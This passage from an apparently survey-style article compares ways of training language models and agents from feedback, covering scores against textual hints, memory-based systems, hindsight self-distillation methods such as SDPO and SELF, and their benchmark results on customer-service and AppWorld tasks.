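| Student | 11.6 | 15.4 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 22.8 | 34.6 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 11.8 | 22.4 | 36.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.8 | 24.4 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 |

Models trained on both scores and hints always learned fastest. Those trained only on hints usually learned much more slowly than those trained only on scores, even though a hint contains more information. Wang and colleagues point out that scores are more frequent, because many replies, such as "thanks, looks good", contain approval or disapproval but no correction. A model trained only on hints learns nothing from these replies.

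How the program uses the text also matters. The researchers tried two systems, Mem0 and Cognee, that leave the model unchanged and store what they learn from conversations for later use. With separate users, both needed an average of 15.1 sessions, about the same as training on both signals (15.0) and about half as many as training on hints alone (29.4). Users evidently said enough in these conversations for a system to learn fairly quickly, but distillation from hints alone made poor use of it.

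Hints reduced the number of sessions needed only when the program chose and used them well. The judge writes several candidate hints, and the program selects the one that least changes the model's set of most likely tokens. In a test with a larger model, the average was 15.8 sessions with scores alone, 12.5 with hints selected this way, and 16.1 with randomly chosen hints. Training the smaller model on both scores and hints took an average of 31.0 sessions, more than twice as many as scores alone, when the program used only the token the model had written instead of the four most likely ones.

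These users were easier to satisfy than most people, because their preferences never changed and simple features such as length or formatting largely determined whether an answer met them. The instructions for the simulated teacher and teaching assistant allowed only short, general requests, such as "make it friendlier", and forbade mentioning the content. A real teacher might give a much more informative hint, such as "you missed that she forgot to carry the one". The student's role is also unclear. The printed instructions call for natural explanations with every step shown and forbid requests to hide the use of AI, but the paper's main text describes a student who wants to hide it.

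Wang and colleagues also found benefits outside conversation. Adding a score for each step to the reward for the final result raised the agent's performance from 0.19 to 0.25 on mathematics problems that required tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in a graphical interface. The agent had trained on the graphical-interface tasks. In the tool-use experiments, adding hints to the scores improved training further. For mathematics problems without tools, the judge that wrote the hints saw the correct answer, which few users' replies would provide.

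### When text does better than a reward

Other methods from 2026 also train a model to act as it would have with hindsight. SERL and HINT-SD, described earlier, differ mainly in where they attach the feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the user's next message directly to the hindsight copy of the model, without a judge to turn it into a hint. In SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues, the copy receives textual feedback, which can include error messages and tool output.

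Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, argue that it is not enough for a model to learn from a copy of itself that sees the feedback. In their method, SELF, the model also learns to predict the environment's response to each action. Training gives learning from the copy a weight of 1 and prediction a weight of 0.2. For example, an agent that can predict that a refund request will fail without an order number has a reason to look up the number first.

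SELF was tested on customer-service tasks from τ-bench and on AppWorld. The table gives success rates in percent for the smaller of two models. GRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task.

| Training | Information used | Customer service | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.2 | 16.7 |
| SDPO | The environment's responses | 30.4 | 20.2 |
| SDPO | The responses, correct information and success labels | 22.5 | 14.3 |
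| GRPO | A reward for success | 33.3 | 28.6 |
| SELF | The environment's responses | 38.7 | 32.1 |

The methods ranked in the same order with the larger model. Text feedback did worse than a reward when the model used it only for hindsight, but better when the model also learned to predict it. SDPO did worse than no training when it was given the correct information and the outcome of each attempt. That fits SERL's results, in which giving the copy more of the run sometimes lowered success.

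SELF needed both of its halves. It solved 29.4 percent of the customer-service tasks without prediction and 20.1 percent with prediction alone, which was fewer than the untrained model solved. The best hindsight copy did not produce the best agent. When Guo and colleagues halved the weight on prediction, the copy's success rate rose from 46.7 to 49.1 percent, but the agent's fell from 38.7 to 36.5 percent. The copy has already seen the response, so it can make choices that the agent cannot make in advance. This may also be why *OpenClaw-RL* does better with hints that keep the copy close to the agent.

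Only SELF learned to predict the environment, so its comparison with GRPO tests more than text against rewards. Guo and colleagues mention other methods that combine prediction with rewards but leave them out of their main comparison. The feedback also came from software rather than people. An error message follows from the action by fixed rules, whereas a person's reply depends on mood, patience and expectations, so it may be harder to predict and less useful as a training target.

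### Where the richer signal won

The experiments don't support a fixed ranking of the classes. Signals with more content often worked better than those with less, but they worked worse when the learner received them too rarely or used them badly.

| Comparison | Result | What differed besides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Six simulated types (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues) | Descriptions usually best, the rest in no fixed order | Steps per label, effort, quality of the simulated teacher |
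| Ratings and recommendations (Bignold and colleagues) | Recommendations more accurate | Effect of late responses |
| Critique and advice (*Newtonian Action Advice*) | Advice less frustrating and more effective | Learning algorithm, speed of the agent's response |
| Scores and hints (Wang and colleagues) | Scores usually faster alone, both together fastest | Frequency, training method |
| Rewards and text (Guo and colleagues) | Either, depending on how the model used the text | Prediction task |

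The frequency and content of feedback are hard to separate because almost any reply can yield a score, but only some contain a correction. Wang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, since their scores and hints come from the same kinds of conversation. A fairer test would be to train one model on hints and another on scores from only the turns that produced a hint. If the model trained on scores still did better, more frequent feedback could not be the reason.

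Comparing the effort each class requires would take a separate test with people, because the requests for friendlier comments came from simulated users and the corrections to 10,000 segments came from a program. In the Mountain Car trial, people who recommended actions gave feedback more often than people who rated them, which suggests that recommending an action is not always more work than rating one. But they had only two directions to choose from and knew the solution in advance.
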